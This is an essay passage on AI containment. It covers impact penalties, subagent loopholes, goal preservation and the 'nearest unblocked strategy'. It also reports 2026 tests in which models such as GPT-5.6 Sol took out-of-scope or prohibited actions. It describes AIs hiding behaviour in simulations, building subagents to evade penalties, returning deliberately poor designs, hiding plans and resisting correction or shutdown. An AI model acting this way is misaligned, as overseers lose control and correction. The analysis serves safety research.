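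*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that the test can give different results for essentially the same causal model, depending on how somebody draws it. It also argues that agency should be a matter of degree, and proposes a continuous measure. For containment, the test is more useful to engineers than to the AI. Engineers could run a program in simulation, change what its actions do and see whether it adapts. A capable optimiser that recognised the simulation might deliberately not adapt, which would violate the assumption of optimal choice, at least in the problem as the engineers had drawn it.

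### What language models treat as themselves

Today's language models have no written definition of themselves, and the word "I" in their answers is ambiguous. *How anthropomorphic assumptions about AI identity might create confusion and suffering* points out that "I" could refer to the response in progress, the conversation, or the weights behind millions of conversations. Experiments can test which of these meanings fits a model's behaviour.

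Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "peace" and "war", and asked them to write one of two AI names after each. A model with no preference would score about 50%. On their companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers.

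When the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, its preference vanished. They suspected that it no longer knew which model it was, because the website adds a hidden instruction with its name. Without such a cue, GPT-4o readily accepted that it was Claude 2.0. They then added one line to tell it who it was, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, with 240 queries for each comparison:

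| What GPT-4o was told | Answers favouring GPT over Gemini | Answers favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o favoured whichever name the researchers had just given it, although they had not changed its weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, but its preference for itself over GPT disappeared instead of reversing. The effect also occurred in models from four other families and with a made-up rival called Kingo.

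Lehr and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning a name would have the same effect. It didn't, since "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for the other model. To test whether the models were just playing a part, the researchers also told them to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preference stayed the same. This is weak evidence against role-playing, because a model told to be fair hasn't been told to stop playing a part.

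The experiments mostly measure word associations in models from 2024 and 2025, with some tests on judging job candidates and proposals for new technology. They don't show what a model would do to protect a copy of itself, or whether it distinguishes one running conversation from another. But they suggest that a rule such as "you must not leave this machine" might apply to a name in a prompt instead of to the weights. That would be a serious weakness in an AI that can start subagents, because it writes their prompts and can give them any name.

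## Defining the AI's effects on the world

Designers who can't decide which programs count as the AI might try to restrict its effects instead. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom contrast a stray electron that leaves the box with a stream of electrons that the AI aims at a security device. Both cross the boundary, but a rule about effects has to allow the stray electron and forbid the stream, which could open the door.

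A rule against any effect on the outside world forbids too much. A running computer draws power and gives off heat, and because the weather is chaotic, slightly warmer air could eventually change where it rains. A penalty for any effect on the world would therefore apply to every option, even shutting down, so it would be useless. Noninterference also requires zero effect, but only on outputs the designers have listed, such as a clerk's screen.

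A measure of an AI's effects can be above zero even when the AI is compared with itself. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measures the "blast radius" of a change to an AI agent, which is roughly how many outcomes the change alters. Running the same unchanged agent twice on 50 airline tasks gave a blast radius of 0.08, because the agent and the simulated user both behave partly at random.

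A rule against intended effects is hard to apply to an expected-utility maximiser, because it gives each outcome a single number that doesn't distinguish the effects it aims at from those it merely foresees. If the bulldozer AI wiped patients' records while taking over a hospital's computers, the rule would allow it, since the AI never aimed at the records. The rule would also forbid the AI from getting the engineers to build its bulldozer, which is the one effect they want, because the AI intends it.

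Designers need to measure how much difference the AI makes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) do this by choosing a baseline and a way to measure how far the world has departed from it. They subtract a multiple of that departure from the AI's reward, so the AI can still have a large effect if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. For example, an agent should break eggs to make an omelette, but shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps when crossing a room.

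### Three baselines

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began, but the world also changes without the AI. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent tries to reach a goal square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for this has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, even though its task doesn't involve the sushi.

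Designers can avoid this by comparing the world with one in which the AI never acts. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI isn't penalized for it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a similar baseline, the world in which nobody successfully switches the AI on. To make this a real possibility, the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The paper also puts the AI in a box, for the unusual purpose of hiding whether it is running. Any visible difference then comes from what the AI does, not from people knowing it is on.

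This baseline creates a different bad incentive, called offsetting. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The bulldozer AI might similarly deliver its design and then sabotage the finished machine, because the machine would not otherwise have existed.

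*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that resets at every step, comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues tried all three baselines with several measures of departure. The results for one version of their own measure, relative reachability, were:

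| Test | Starting state | AI never acts | AI does nothing from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | fails | passes | passes |
| Rescue the vase and leave it intact | passes | fails | passes |
| Don't push a box into a corner | passes | passes | passes |

A badly designed penalty can be worse than none. On a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, while an agent whose penalty used the wrong baseline scored 0 on both.

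Doing nothing from now on also has weaknesses as a baseline. An agent that puts a vase on the belt is not penalized, because the vase is still intact right after the action and later breaks even if the agent stops acting. The designers can fix this by comparing predictions of how the world would develop after the action and after inaction. A harder problem is that inaction is sometimes dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If the AI did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the AI is not penalized for spilling the coffee.

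One suggested baseline for a driver is following the road, but that works only for driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a more general baseline from work on judging an AI's performance. Kosoy's proposal is to compare the AI with one that always hands the decision to a human. In the driving example, the comparison would be with a human driver, who probably wouldn't crash. But the AI would then have to predict what the human would do.

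### Low impact across billions of measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

where *u* is the utility of the task, *R* is the size of the footprint, and μ determines how much the footprint matters. They want *u* to have a maximum that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, because otherwise it might accept a huge penalty for an even larger gain. A maximum can also help by itself. If any bulldozer that moves at least 300 cubic metres counts as 300, the certain design is worth 300 and the break-in is worth only 0.7 × 300 = 210.

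Defining *R* is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins. They don't want to count this as a large impact, since any small event could have swung the election. They therefore compare probabilities instead of actual events. If the AI can't predict how breakfast will affect the vote, Alice's chance of winning is about the same whether the AI is on or off.

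Their main proposal describes the world by billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that gained great power could hardly avoid disturbing some of them. Let *V* be one complete set of readings, *X* the event that the AI is on, and ¬*X* the event that it is off. One possible measure is

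*R* = the largest value of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)| over all possible sets of readings

Suppose the only measurement is whether a county's electricity use breaks its record tomorrow. The probability is 0.02 if the bulldozer AI is off and 0.30 if it tries to take over a thousand computers, so *R* is 0.28. With μ = 1,000 and no maximum on *u*, the attempt is worth 350 − (1,000 × 0.28) = 70. The AI prefers to stay on its own machine, where it expects 320 and makes almost no difference to the county's electricity use.

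This version of the formula is flawed because adding measurements that the AI doesn't affect can shrink the penalty. Suppose the designers add ten, each of which works like a coin toss. Each electricity result divides into 1,024 equally likely sets of readings, so the largest difference falls to 0.28/1,024, or about 0.0003. The penalty is only about 0.3, and the AI breaks in. Armstrong and Levinstein want many measurements because each one should make a large impact harder to hide, but here the extra measurements make it easier. Adding up the differences over all the sets would solve this, because the total stays at 0.56 however many coin tosses the designers add. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and say that softer versions might work.

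The measurements don't need perfect definitions. A closing price can be defined as the signal on a particular wire, since the AI only has to predict the signal. But the designers have to leave out any measurement that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by how easy it is to detect. If no trace remains of someone who may have lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. To apply this idea to an AI, an ideal investigator could receive randomly chosen facts about the world fifty years after the AI's run. The smaller the share of facts the investigator needs to reach ten-to-one odds for or against the AI having been on, the larger the impact.

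For any of these measures, the designers have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in steps until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million of these reductions and then do something dangerous at the next. There may be no safe value. If people would report and discuss anything the AI did, even a harmless answer could influence economic policy or later AI research, and the AI might be able to predict that influence.

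### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure an AI's footprint by the options it destroys. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the AI can still return to the baseline, would be the same after one broken vase as after a hundred, because the AI can't return in either case. An agent that had broken one vase would then have no reason to spare the rest.

Relative reachability instead considers every possible state of the world. Let reach(*s*, *x*) be 1 if the AI can get from state *s* to state *x*, and 0 if it can't. (In another version, states that take longer to reach count for less.) If *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline state, the penalty is

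the average over all states *x* of max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking the first would still be 0.5, and breaking all the others would add less than 0.5. The designers could correct this by giving some states more weight than others, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could teach the AI to do this.

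Relative reachability worked well on the box test, in which the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Agents took the shortest route if they had no penalty or if their penalty depended only on whether they could return to the baseline. Agents penalized using relative reachability took the longer route, which left the box where they could still move it.

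Krakovna and colleagues admit that nobody can calculate the exact measure in environments much more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states. A world described completely by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. The AI would also need a good list of the world's states, and the list would have to change if the AI's ontology changed.

### Keeping the AI's power constant

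Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues propose, doesn't need a list of states. The designers give the AI a set of side goals, and the penalty depends on how much an action would change the AI's ability to achieve each of them. Let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the most that the AI could expect to get of side goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then devoted itself to that goal. The score of an action is

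task reward − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|, summed over all side goals

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The side goals are hypothetical. The AI has no wish to achieve them, and only needs to estimate how well it could.

Suppose the bulldozer AI has two side goals, finding large prime numbers and keeping its machine room cool. If it does nothing, it could achieve 10 on primes and 4 on cooling. If it takes over more computers, it could achieve 13 on primes and still 4 on cooling. The takeover earns 5 for the task, and λ is 2. Its score is

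5 − 2 × (|13 − 10| + |4 − 4|) = −1

Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI refuses. The designers never mentioned computers or break-ins. The penalty applies because more computers would help with almost anything, including primes. (Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by a scaling term, so that the units of the side goals don't matter. If they used the total for doing nothing, here 14, λ would have to be above about 23 for the AI to refuse.)

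The reasoning is that very different goals depend on the same things. An agent that breaks equipment or loses its freedom to move becomes worse at most tasks, including whatever task its designers should have given it. An agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals probably stays able to achieve the right one. Turner and colleagues found that even random side goals worked in their gridworlds, and that five were enough.

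The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because of the off-switch. An AI that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost everything, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In the main comparison, the full method passed all five tests, which required the agent to:

- keep a crate out of a corner
- avoid bumping into a person
- leave the off-switch working
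- rescue a vase without putting it back in danger
- let a moving pallet continue on its way

An agent with no penalty passed only the last two tests. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch but passed every other test. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a more recent design that penalises only negative effects, so the design may have the same weakness.

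Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, the off-switch and the vase. But Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so these results are better evidence about those two choices than about which measure is better. Their own method, attainable utility preservation, also failed the off-switch test when the agent had no model to predict delayed effects. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to more complex environments.

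### When a subagent has the power

Now suppose the bulldozer AI doesn't take over the computers itself. Instead, it writes a subagent that takes them over and refuses to obey the AI. If the AI devoted itself to finding primes, it would still have only its own machine, so it could still achieve 10 on primes and 4 on cooling. The score is

5 − 2 × (|10 − 10| + |4 − 4|) = 5

The AI goes ahead. A program working on the AI's task now controls the extra computers, but the penalty has fallen from 6 to zero because the AI's own abilities haven't changed.

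Armstrong develops this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A subagent might change the AI's abilities by accident, for example by getting in its way. So the AI programs the subagent to watch it. If the AI ever starts pursuing a side goal, the subagent will help or hinder it just enough to keep its ability unchanged. Otherwise, the subagent can do as it likes. The AI never pursues a side goal, but the penalty depends on what would happen if it did.

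Once the subagent is running, the AI can do nothing forever. If the designers penalize each action by comparing it with doing nothing, the AI then receives no penalty, whatever the subagent does. They can make this harder to exploit by comparing two predicted futures when the AI creates the subagent: one in which it creates the subagent and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The penalty for creating the subagent then takes into account what the subagent is predicted to do.

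The baseline in which the AI never acts gives the subagent less freedom, but Armstrong shows that it still leaves a loophole. In his example, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and pays a penalty if it becomes better able to get a red button pressed. The short way to the blue button passes near the red one, so the robot should take a long detour. Instead, it builds a second robot and sends it the short way. The penalty depends on how soon the first robot could reach the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved. The second robot can go right up to the red button, but it can't press it without causing a penalty, because the first robot could then get the button pressed just by waiting. The penalty therefore no longer restricts what the AI is able to do, only what actually happens, which is a weaker restriction.

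The designers could try to close this gap by including the subagent's abilities in the calculation. They would then have to decide what counts as a subagent, which is the problem of self-definition again. Armstrong points out that the second robot could be replaced by something with no mind or goals, such as a boulder that the first robot sets rolling towards the blue button. The designers can ask what a robot could achieve if it pursued the red button, but the question makes no sense for a boulder. If they instead count everything the AI has set in motion, they again include the engineers.

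An AI can use the same loophole without building anything. If the robot locks its wheels so that it can only go straight, it can pass the red button without becoming able to reach it. Limiting its own future choices reduces the penalty for what it does now. Armstrong's examples are simple, and a larger set of side goals would put more constraints on any subagent. But he argues that an intelligent AI could probably satisfy many constraints at once, and that it only needs to make the penalty smaller.

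Relative reachability is less vulnerable to this because it penalises lost abilities, and creating an independent subagent doesn't remove the penalty. If the robot gives its only legs to a second robot that ignores it, it can reach fewer states and is penalised. It avoids the penalty if the second robot obeys its orders, because it can then still reach those states. However, penalising only losses doesn't limit the AI's power, even without subagents.

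Armstrong and Levinstein's measurements don't depend on who has the power. If a subagent takes over a thousand computers, the county's electricity use rises just as much as if the AI had taken them over itself. But their baseline may still need a definition of what counts as the AI. They acknowledge that if the gas blocked the signal to switch the AI on, people would probably try again. The world "without the AI" would then soon contain it, and the difference between the two worlds might be small even if the AI did a great deal of harm. They suggest making the AI ignore such attempts, but somebody would have to decide which later runs, and which copies on other machines, count as attempts to run the same AI.

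### Replies and newer measures

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that good measures would have to become more complex as environments did. The commenter compared subagents to children. If a child breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on the child's age and much else, and people use complicated rules to decide. Turner replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. His evidence bears on the objection only if some of those environments allowed an agent to build a subagent. The commenter also noted that the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people. Designers want the AI to ignore an engineer who gets better at a task through her own efforts, but not a program that the AI wrote to do the same task.

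Another criticism is that the AI has to know the state of the world to compare it with the baseline. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that this makes impact measures hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to an AI that is uncertain about the world. The AI uses its beliefs before and after an action to estimate the average value of each side goal, and the penalty is the average change in these estimates. Nayebi ranks avoiding this penalty below deferring to people, preserving the off-switch and telling the truth, but above the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher goal. This removes the need to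 fine-tune μ or λ between values that make the AI useless and values that make it dangerous, at least if the AI's maximum task reward is known.

In Nayebi's basic, single-round version, "doing nothing" means that the world stays exactly as it is. In a world that changes by itself, this definition would bring back the sushi problem. Nayebi also requires any subagent to obey shutdown commands, and extends the guarantees to agents that create others. This deals with subagents more directly than a penalty on the AI's own abilities. But a boulder can't obey a shutdown command, so the designers still have to decide which of the AI's creations the requirement covers.

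*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the side goals with scores from any collection of overseers, such as smaller AIs, and raises the penalty's weight after each bad outcome. This makes the weight easier to choose, as long as people notice the bad outcomes and can survive them.

For agents based on language models, researchers more often rely on tests and external guards than on a penalty in the agent's goal. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that give each action only the permissions it needs or block actions that would be hard to reverse. These guards are a form of external containment, and they check one action at a time without having to measure all of the AI's effects on the world. But someone still has to decide what counts as hard to reverse. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* points out that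 developers can restore an agent's old instructions or weights but can't take back answers it has already given. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the earlier work, found that a formal definition of low impact was still hard to find, and none of these newer methods supplies one for the world as a whole.

### Exempting the answer

People want answers from a boxed AI, and those answers may affect the world more than anything else it does. If the bulldozer design is good, factories will build thousands of the machines, which will change landscapes. A penalty on the AI's effects that is strong enough to prevent a break-in might therefore also prevent the AI from delivering the design. Bostrom's version of domesticity exempts the effects of giving an accurate answer, but designers still need a way to separate those effects from the AI's other effects.

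Armstrong and Levinstein do this by comparing worlds in which the same message comes out. If the AI is off, another device produces a random message, so every possible message *O* has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty becomes

*R* = the largest value of |P(*V* | *X*, *O*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*, *O*)| over all possible sets of readings

Suppose the AI sends a particular bulldozer design. The formula compares the world where the AI sent it with one where the random device happened to produce the same design. The engineers build the same bulldozer in both, so its effects cancel out. A break-in happens only in the world with the AI, so it still counts.

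Harmful effects of the design cancel out too. If the design contains a program that takes over a thousand computers when the engineers switch the bulldozer on, the program does so in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their method confines the danger to the message but doesn't make the message safe.

A narrower exemption would depend on a result instead of the AI's message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a year later the AI's owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. The designers compare a world in which the AI chose the winner with one in which a random choice won. A random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, so the second world is unusual but not strange. If the AI's recommendation made its owners rich by crashing the economy, the world would be very different from one in which they had been lucky, so the AI would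 be penalized.

The comparison works only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. A random choice among a thousand stocks meets that condition, but a random message almost never describes a working bulldozer. The designers could use human engineers as the alternative source, so the AI would increase the chance of a design people might have produced anyway. For a design far beyond human ability, success without the AI would be so improbable that the comparison would offer little assurance.

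Another method divides the answer between two AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine people aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other calculates the vertical one. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has little effect and neither AI has a reason to withhold it. When people combine the two coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. If either AI hid something harmful in its coordinate, the harm would still count as an effect in worlds where the other is off.

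The method works only while neither AI learns that the other is on. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would see that the other was on but have to act as if it were off. Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour would then probably become undefined. The people using the method also need to know how to divide the answer into parts that do little on their own. This is easy with two coordinates, but half a bulldozer design may already contain a complete harmful program.

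The laser example also shows that several AIs with small footprints can have a large effect together. In that example people arranged the effect deliberately, but it could also happen by accident if a company ran thousands of low-impact AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. They call this a patch for one known problem, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more objections, which may be before it is safe.

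## Whether internal containment survives strong optimisation

Designers can patch the gaps they notice in an AI's goals, but a capable optimiser examines far more strategies than they do, so it may find others. The case for internal containment is that an AI with the right goals has no reason to look for gaps.

### Why an AI might protect its own limits

A barrier has to defeat every escape the AI attempts, whereas an AI that values staying in its box attempts none and has a reason to keep that value. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AIs will protect their utility functions from modification, because an AI judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot that values playing chess. It would resist being made to value checkers as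 well, because it would then play less chess.

In the same way, the bulldozer AI would protect its penalty of 1,000 for using another computer. Suppose it could rewrite itself without the penalty. The new version would try to take over the thousand computers, but the current AI still has the penalty, so it values that future at −350. Keeping the penalty is worth 320, so the AI keeps it. If the new version had a 0.9 chance of breaking in, removing the penalty would be worth even less to the current AI, at 0.9 × (500 − 1,000) = −450. Greater ability therefore gives this AI more reason to keep its penalty, even though it helps an AI defeat a barrier.

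The argument depends on the AI being able to predict what its next version will do, which is still an open problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about. It also has exceptions. Self-Aware Systems suggests that an AI might accept a change to its goals if refusing would be worse for those goals. An AI that had become very poor might take payment to promote a company's products, and one that had lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Similarly, an AI that valued staying in its box might agree to weaker limits if it would otherwise be replaced by an AI with none.

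A bigger problem is that an AI also protects the mistakes in its goals. Suppose the penalty doesn't cover sending a search program to other computers, so the AI still values that plan at 350. The engineers notice and want to extend the penalty, after which the AI could expect only 320. It therefore has a reason to stop them, or to hide the plan until they can no longer make the change. Goal preservation helps the designers only if the limit is right before the AI can resist changes to it.

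### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky turned the case for internal containment into a design rule, the non-adversarial principle. The article on it at Arbital, a website where he set out his views on AI safety, states that an AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. If the AI isn't ready to use the internet, they should try to build one that would do nothing online even if it were connected.

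Designers who rely on an air gap expect the AI to search for a way onto the internet and find nothing. But the search may include kinds of strategy they never imagined, so they can hardly be confident of having ruled them all out. The argument for internal containment is that everything the computer does follows from code the designers chose to run, so it would be better not to run that search at all.

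A penalty alone doesn't satisfy this principle. The bulldozer AI still considers the break-in, calculates its value as −350 and rejects it. If it then considers ten thousand variations, it will find any that the penalty misses, even though it never set out to escape. Boxed myopic AI comes closer to satisfying the principle, because nothing that happens outside its room can bring it a reward in the current episode.

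Arbital acknowledges that nobody knows how to implement the principle in general, and uses the off-switch to show why. An AI whose task is to fetch coffee can't fetch it after being shut down, so it has a reason to resist the switch. If designers remove one reason to resist, the AI tends to find another way around the switch, such as manipulation or subagents, which are also problems for indifference methods. Designers could try to keep the AI from thinking about the switch, but an accurate picture of the world includes it.

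Arbital also proposes the omnipotence test, a thought experiment in which designers ask whether their AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. The bulldozer AI would fail this test because it could leave every other computer alone and still force the engineers to build the largest bulldozer that physics allows.

Yudkowsky accepts barriers as a fallback. Nuclear power stations have concrete shells in case the core melts down, even though the plan is for that never to happen. Similarly, he would keep an AI under development off the internet, but if it ever tried to get out, its designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

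### How often a search finds a mistake

The case against internal containment begins with how reliable a rule has to be. Suppose a rule wrongly permits a fraction *p* of the strategies that it should forbid, and the AI examines *n* of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at a million, the chance is 0.63. With *n* at ten million, it is 0.99995. To keep the chance below 1% for ten million strategies, the rule's error rate could be no higher than about one in a billion.

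An AI that picked one of these strategies at random would get past the rule only once in a million times. But if a break-in that the rule wrongly permits is worth 350 and the best honest design is worth 320, a capable optimiser chooses the break-in whenever its search includes one. The rule then fails in 63% of searches.

This toy model assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely. A rule that wrongly permits one kind of subagent probably permits thousands of similar ones. Suppose the million strategies fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the rule is either right or wrong about a whole group. The chance of finding a mistake then drops from 63% to about 0.1%, but the average number of mistakes is still one because each wrong group contains 1,000 of them.

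The model also assumes that every mistake is worth exploiting. If only one in ten wrongly permitted strategies is worth more than 320, a search of a million strategies has about a 10% chance of finding a useful one.

The model's other main assumption, that the search is random, understates the danger. A capable optimiser concentrates on strategies that serve its goal, and forbidden strategies often serve it well, which is why designers had to forbid them. Such an AI might find a gap after a few hundred attempts. The 0.63 figure is therefore not an estimate for any real AI, but the calculation shows why a low error rate on randomly chosen cases offers little reassurance.

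### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's name for the likely result of patching a goal is the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes it as a sequence. The AI has a utility function *U*₁, under which its best strategy is *X*₁. The designers dislike *X*₁, so they subtract a penalty *P*₁ that is meant to exclude it:

*U*₂ = *U*₁ − *P*₁

The best strategy under *U*₂ is often *X*₂, which resembles *X*₁ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty. The designers then need another penalty, *P*₂, and so on.

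In the article's example, an AI's goal is to make people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes clever enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, so it starts designing a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it plans to pay people to do so, and when they forbid that too, it plans an advertising campaign. After the next patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the programmers think they have succeeded. But it keeps getting more capable and eventually thinks of altering people's brains directly, by which time nobody can change its goals against its will.

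"Stay in the box" could fail in the same way. Suppose the bulldozer engineers start with no penalty and add one each time they discover a plan they dislike:

| What the engineers have just penalised | The AI's next plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Break into a thousand computers | 350 |
| Logging in to another computer | Send a search program to an online simulation service | 345 |
| Running its own programs elsewhere | Ask the engineers for a larger computer | 340 |
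| Asking for more computing power | Return a poor design, so that the engineers decide to try again on a larger computer | 330 |
| Making a design worse on purpose | Return the best design it has | 320 |

After the last patch, the AI behaves exactly as the engineers want. They can't tell whether it has run out of ways to get more computers or just hasn't thought of the next one, and an upgrade could enable it to find one.

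According to Arbital, designers should expect this pattern when three conditions hold. First, the AI searches for whatever serves its goal. Second, it acts in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring strategies. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because it has only nine squares and a ban on the centre square leaves nothing that is almost the centre. Third, the designers cannot define exactly what they want. Chess doesn't meet this condition. It is also too complicated to search completely, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

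The last condition matters most for containment. Designers who confine an AI's goal to a simulated room can define the room almost as exactly as a chessboard, because they wrote everything in it. They can't do this for a room in a real building with cables, visitors and an electricity supply. Internal containment is therefore most likely to work when the AI's goal concerns only things the designers have specified completely.

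A commenter on the article, identified only as Paul, agreed that patching a goal looks "totally doomed" but doubted that this mattered much. He expected sensible developers to avoid AIs that maximise an explicitly written goal, because such designs fail for many other reasons too. He favoured AIs that choose actions people would approve of. The reply was that even these AIs would probably maximise something over a large set of strategies once someone worked out the details. If so, the nearest unblocked strategy would be to get people's approval for something they would reject if they understood it.

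*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers AIs that refuse certain actions outright, without weighing the consequences, much as an honest person refuses to lie. It acknowledges that this does not solve the problem if the AI also has long-term goals. The AI could keep to every refusal and still look for the nearest route to its goals that the refusals don't rule out.

Arbital recommends whitelisting, which means letting the AI use only strategies that its designers have approved, instead of every strategy they haven't forbidden. For example, the designers might permit only arrangements of 200 standard parts. As the AI becomes more capable, it can find more strategies that a list of prohibitions misses, but the set of permitted arrangements stays the same. The AI still gets better at choosing among those arrangements, so the designers have to check whether any of them could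 do harm. Whitelisting also rules out every good design that needs a new part.

### A rule obeyed and a purpose shared

All these failures involve an AI that obeys a limit as written. An AI might instead share the purpose behind the limit. If an AI that followed only the wording noticed that the simulation service runs any program it receives, it would use the service to search for better designs. An AI that shared the engineers' purpose would tell them about the gap, even if no rule required it to.

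Such an AI wouldn't need a written definition of the box, just as someone looking after a friend's house can usually tell what the friend would mind without a list of forbidden rooms. But the AI would still need an accurate concept of what the engineers want, and that concept can be complicated even when a short phrase describes it. Arbital's example is "poisonous", a word people use easily even though the molecules it covers have no simple chemical description. If an AI's concept of "outside the box" is slightly wrong, a search of ten million strategies may find one that exploits the error, whether the concept came from a rulebook or from training.

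A shared purpose would make such errors less dangerous if it included letting people correct the AI. An AI that was unsure whether a plan counted as leaving would then have a reason to ask. Its concept of leaving would have to be good enough to recognise doubtful cases, but not to decide all of them correctly. Designers would also have to make the AI want an honest answer more than it wants permission.

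Training an AI to share a purpose is also hard. Schroeder de Witt concluded that only the agents' goals may be able to protect a customer's secrets, but warns that such goals are difficult to specify. Goals are hardest to specify when they combine a task with a conflicting limit, as in "design the best bulldozer, but don't leave".

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, illustrates the difference between a rule and its purpose. AISI gave AI agents a simulated network to attack and live internet access for downloading tools. According to OpenAI, AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network, and the instructions named the systems in scope and several out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the network. AISI considers it a possible cause that the instructions didn't explain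 how the agents could and couldn't use the open internet. Clearer instructions might have prevented this, but an AI that shared the testers' purpose wouldn't have needed them.

### Whether trained models stayed within scope in 2026

Today's language models have no written utility function. Instead, their developers train them to do only what the user has authorised. Tests of this training are the best available evidence on internal containment, though these models are probably much weaker than the optimisers in the theoretical arguments.

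In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of models' ability to attack computer systems. AISI counts a model as cheating if the model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model cheated at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

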